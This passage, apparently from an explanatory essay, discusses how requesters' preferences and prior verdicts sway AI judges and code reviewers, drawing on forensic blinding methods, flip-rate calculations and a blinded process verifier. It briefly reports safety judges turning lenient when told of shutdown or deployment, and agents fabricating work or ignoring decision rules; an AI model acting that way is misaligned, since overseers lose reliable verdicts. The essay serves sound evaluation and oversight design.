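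Agent judges make the first step harder. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that automated reviewers can search project files, read the review history and look things up on the web. An agent might find the deleted description this way unless the requester restricts its tools as well as its prompt.

A program or model separate from the verifier should remove cues to the requester's preference, because removing them requires reading them. Using a separate model also worked better when Dubois and colleagues rewrote users' statements as questions.

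### Evidence before context in forensic science

Forensic examiners often learn things about a suspect that are irrelevant to the evidence they are examining. According to *Biased and Biasing*, more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. Such details can affect how people perceive evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with the faces of three candidates. They thought the candidate with a history of similar crimes looked most like the perpetrator, although the experimenters had assigned the histories at random.

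A suspect's criminal record is easy to withhold from a fingerprint examiner, who doesn't need it. The suspect's fingerprints are harder to withhold, because the examiner has to compare them with the print from the crime scene. But an examiner who sees them before studying that print may read matching features into a smudge.

*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which initially withholds the suspect's sample from the forensic examiner. The examiner sees it only after analysing the crime-scene evidence, documenting the findings and stating a confidence level for them.

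An earlier version of the method let examiners revise their findings freely afterwards, as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or allowing examiners to add findings but not delete them. Another option is to base the limit on how confident the examiner was. An examiner could revise a tentative finding fairly easily, but changing one that had seemed certain might require a blind review by a second examiner or be forbidden.

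The confidence rule would also work well for agent judges. In the database migration described earlier, the judge without a note passed the work with 0.99 confidence. If that judge had switched to a fail after hearing about the expert, the rule would have sent the case to another judge that didn't know the expert's verdict.

When there are several pieces of context to reveal, their order also matters. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is unclear how investigators could apply this at a real crime scene. Applying it to a language model should be easier, because a program can control what enters the prompt and when.

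### What happens after the reveal

People can still abandon a verdict they gave before seeing background information. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed autopsy photographs from four fatal shootings to 252 people involved in death investigations. Each participant also received background stories and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide, before or after the autopsy photographs.

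These are the shares of final verdicts that matched the background, leaving out missing answers:

| Order | Suicide verdicts, suicide background | Homicide verdicts, homicide background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background first, autopsy second | 45% | 59% |
| Autopsy first, background second | 68% | 80% |

The background had more influence when it came last. Among participants who saw the autopsy first and then a suicide background, suicide verdicts rose from 13% to 68%, and homicide verdicts fell from 46% to 4%.

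Much of this change may have been reasonable. In one homicide story, police shot the woman as she began to raise her gun, and that account is better evidence of how she died than a photograph of the wound. So the experiment suggests that a final verdict can depend heavily on the context even when the examiner began without it, but it doesn't measure bias. A requester who reads only the final verdict loses most of the protection, which comes from the saved blind verdict.

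Liu and Gao tried the same order with a code reviewer. DeepSeek-chat reviewed each function without the analysis tool's notes, then reconsidered its verdict with them. Compared with showing the notes at the start, this raised accuracy by about 5 points when the reviewer saw all the true notes. The gain was about the same when the notes contained a false claim that a check was present, but that test used fewer functions, and the gain could have been due to chance.

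### Removing the cue from code reviews

Alexopoulos and colleagues removed descriptions, commit messages and comments from code submissions that had misled automated reviewers, and the reviewers recovered most of the detections they had lost. Removing the description alone was less reliable. A requester who hides their preference in only one of these places may therefore gain much less than expected.

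### A verifier that doesn't know who did the work

In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built blinding into a system for assessing AI agents on long research tasks, such as designing virus shells for gene therapy. One verifier scores the agent's result against a hidden answer. A separate process verifier reads the log of the agent's actions and scores how well the agent worked, including whether it supported its claims with evidence and considered alternative explanations.

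The process verifier sees neither the outcome nor the agent's identity. The system also removes the agent's private reasoning from the log, so that the score depends on what the agent did. The only exception to the blinding is a separate check for fabricated work, which has access to the outcome.

In one of its two scoring methods, the process verifier grades up to 25 aspects of the work, each from 0 to 2. One model proposes a grade and quotes steps from the log. A second model has to argue for a different grade, and a third settles any remaining disagreement. The system checks every quotation against the log, which makes it harder for a model to invent support for its grade.

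Across 409 logs, the verifier's blind scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the hidden outcome scores (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). The correlation was 0.24 for the virus-shell tasks and 0.65 for tasks on training and running language models. The verifier could therefore recognise better work without knowing who did it or how it turned out.

Wang, Feng and colleagues didn't measure how much the blinding reduced drift. To do so, they would have had to score the same logs again with the outcome or the agent's name visible, but their controlled comparisons changed parts of the agent being assessed. Hiding the name is still a sensible precaution, because Betley and colleagues found that coding agents favoured answers credited to certain models.

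### Blinding or calibration

Hiding which verdict the requester wants takes nothing useful away from the verifier, but hiding descriptions and earlier verdicts can remove useful information. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a description conveys the developer's intent and helps reviewers interpret changes that the code alone may not explain. For example, deleting a login check is a serious bug if the page is private, but the right change if the page is meant to be public.

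Liu and Gao found that removing the analysis tool's assurances from its notes didn't help DeepSeek-chat when the assurances were false, and lowered detection of vulnerable functions by 10 points when the notes were true.

Brown and colleagues argue for calibrating agent judges instead of blinding them to the earlier verdict. A calibrated judge would see that verdict but accept it only if its own investigation confirmed it. Their main reason is that blinding would lose the one-third of helpful flips that came from better investigation.

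A rough calculation shows how much those corrections are worth. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items without a cue, and the cue always opposes its verdict. The flip rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the test of countermeasures, with and without the one-line warning, give these results:

| Treatment | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
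| Cue, no warning | 18% of 80 = 14.4 | 30% of 20 = 6.0 | 71.6 |
| Cue with warning | 5% of 80 = 4.0 | 12% of 20 = 2.4 | 78.4 |
| Blinded | 0 | 0 | 80.0 |

Blinding gives the best result here. Without the warning, the cue breaks even when the judge's accuracy *a* satisfies

0.18 × *a* = 0.30 × (1 − *a*)

which gives *a* = 62.5%. Such a cue helps only a judge whose accuracy is below that. This assumes that the flip rates stay constant as accuracy changes, which is doubtful, since a judge that is often wrong is probably working on harder items and may be easier to sway.

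The result also depends on which estimate of the flip rates is right. The counts from the main experiment imply rates of about 11% and 33% for the same judge. At those rates, the judge would end at 78 without the warning, and the break-even accuracy would be about 75%.

If two of the six corrections came from better investigation, a judge calibrated to keep those two and otherwise ignore the cue would score 82, two points above the blinded judge. Counting the corrections that came from rereading evidence would add about two more. No countermeasure that Brown and colleagues tested was that selective. Telling the judge to search every piece of work for unmet requirements might prompt the same extra checks without suggesting a verdict, but they tested their evidence checklist only with the note present.

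The case for calibration is stronger when the earlier reviewer is usually right. Suppose the reviewer is also right on 80 of the 100 items and makes mistakes independently of the judge. They will disagree on 32 items, and each will be right on half of them. At the unwarned flip rates, seeing the reviewer's verdict turns 2.9 of the judge's right verdicts wrong and corrects 4.8 wrong ones, so the judge ends up right on 81.9 items, about two more than if it were blinded.

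But, as with a user's own belief, the requester can get more from the two opinions by keeping them separate. Of 100 items, the blinded judge and the reviewer agree on 68 and are both right on 64 of those, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. The requester can send the other 32 to a person. If the judge sees the reviewer's verdict first, they agree on about 76 items but are right on only 91% of those. Their shared mistakes rise from 4 to about 7, including some that would otherwise have shown up as disagreements.

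An Oregon court applied similar reasoning in April 2024. As *Biased and Biasing* recounts, the court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew those conclusions before starting.

Calibration is workable for claims that a verifier can check. Liu and Gao used a separate request to compare each of the tool's claims with the code, then showed the reviewer which claims the code confirmed and which it contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been due to chance.

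During development, hiding the contradicted claims improved DeepSeek-chat's accuracy by 6 points, while displaying them as contradicted improved it by 13. But this kind of checking only works on specific claims, not on a wish or a note that an expert found the work unsatisfactory but didn't explain why.

### Asking with opposite wishes

A requester who doubts that blinding is complete can test how easily a stated wish changes the verdict by asking twice in separate conversations, once with "I hope this passes" and once with "I hope this fails". If the verdicts differ, the requester should discard both and get a blinded verdict or ask a person. If they match, the wish probably didn't decide the result.

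Random variation can look like drift. A judge that passes a borderline essay on 80% of runs, whatever the requester wants, will give different verdicts on two runs 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The requester therefore needs repeated runs, including some with identical wording, as in any drift experiment. Liu and Gao rejected one explanation of their results for a similar reason, after finding that prompt changes with no relevant content flipped about as many verdicts as the false notes did.

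The check also misses any influence that both requests share, such as a hint left in a code comment. Opposite cues can even push a judge in the same direction, as when the prospects of shutdown and deployment both made safety judges more lenient.

Matching verdicts can also be wrong. In Liu and Gao's experiment, neither false assurances nor false alarms shifted Kimi K2.6's verdicts, but it flagged most functions and cleared only 22% of the patched ones even with true notes. A verifier like this could pass an opposite-wish check and still be a poor reviewer. Their comparison of false claims in both directions is the nearest precedent for the check, but they used it to compare models, not to screen individual verdicts, so it is unclear how many bad verdicts the check would catch in practice.

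### Fixing the decision rule beforehand

Requesters can limit how much their preference influences a verdict by fixing the decision rule before the verifier sees the work. The rule should list the requirements, define what counts as meeting each one, and specify how the findings combine into a verdict. A program should combine the findings, because data-analysis agents often left decision rules out of their plans or ignored them in their conclusions.

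In one of the agent-judge cases from Brown and colleagues, the task required three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of editing commands). A judge with a fail note confirmed that the macros met this requirement, then lowered its score because two of them were trivial. A fixed list of requirements would have ruled out that objection.

In the other case, the agent had to provide a link to a film's cast page, but it gave the page's name and a footnote instead. The judge passed the work when it saw no note, on the grounds that the footnote implied the link, but when it saw a fail note, it treated the same footnote as a missing link and failed the work. A list of requirements wouldn't have prevented this unless it specified whether a footnote was enough.

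For research problems with no known answer, *Apodex Discovery* fixes the scoring measures and baselines in advance and keeps some of the test material sealed until submissions close. This prevents anyone from choosing a measure because it favours a particular result.

Liu and Gao saw the value of such rules when their own result failed to replicate. They first tried four ways of presenting the tool's notes, and the best one raised accuracy in the presence of false assurances by 18 points on 83 functions. On 66 new functions, the gain fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. They then compared further methods on separate data, chose one by a rule set in advance, and tested it once on unseen functions. A requester who tries several rubrics and keeps the one that gives the verdict they like best is also selecting on the result, even if the verifier never learns which verdict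 they wanted.
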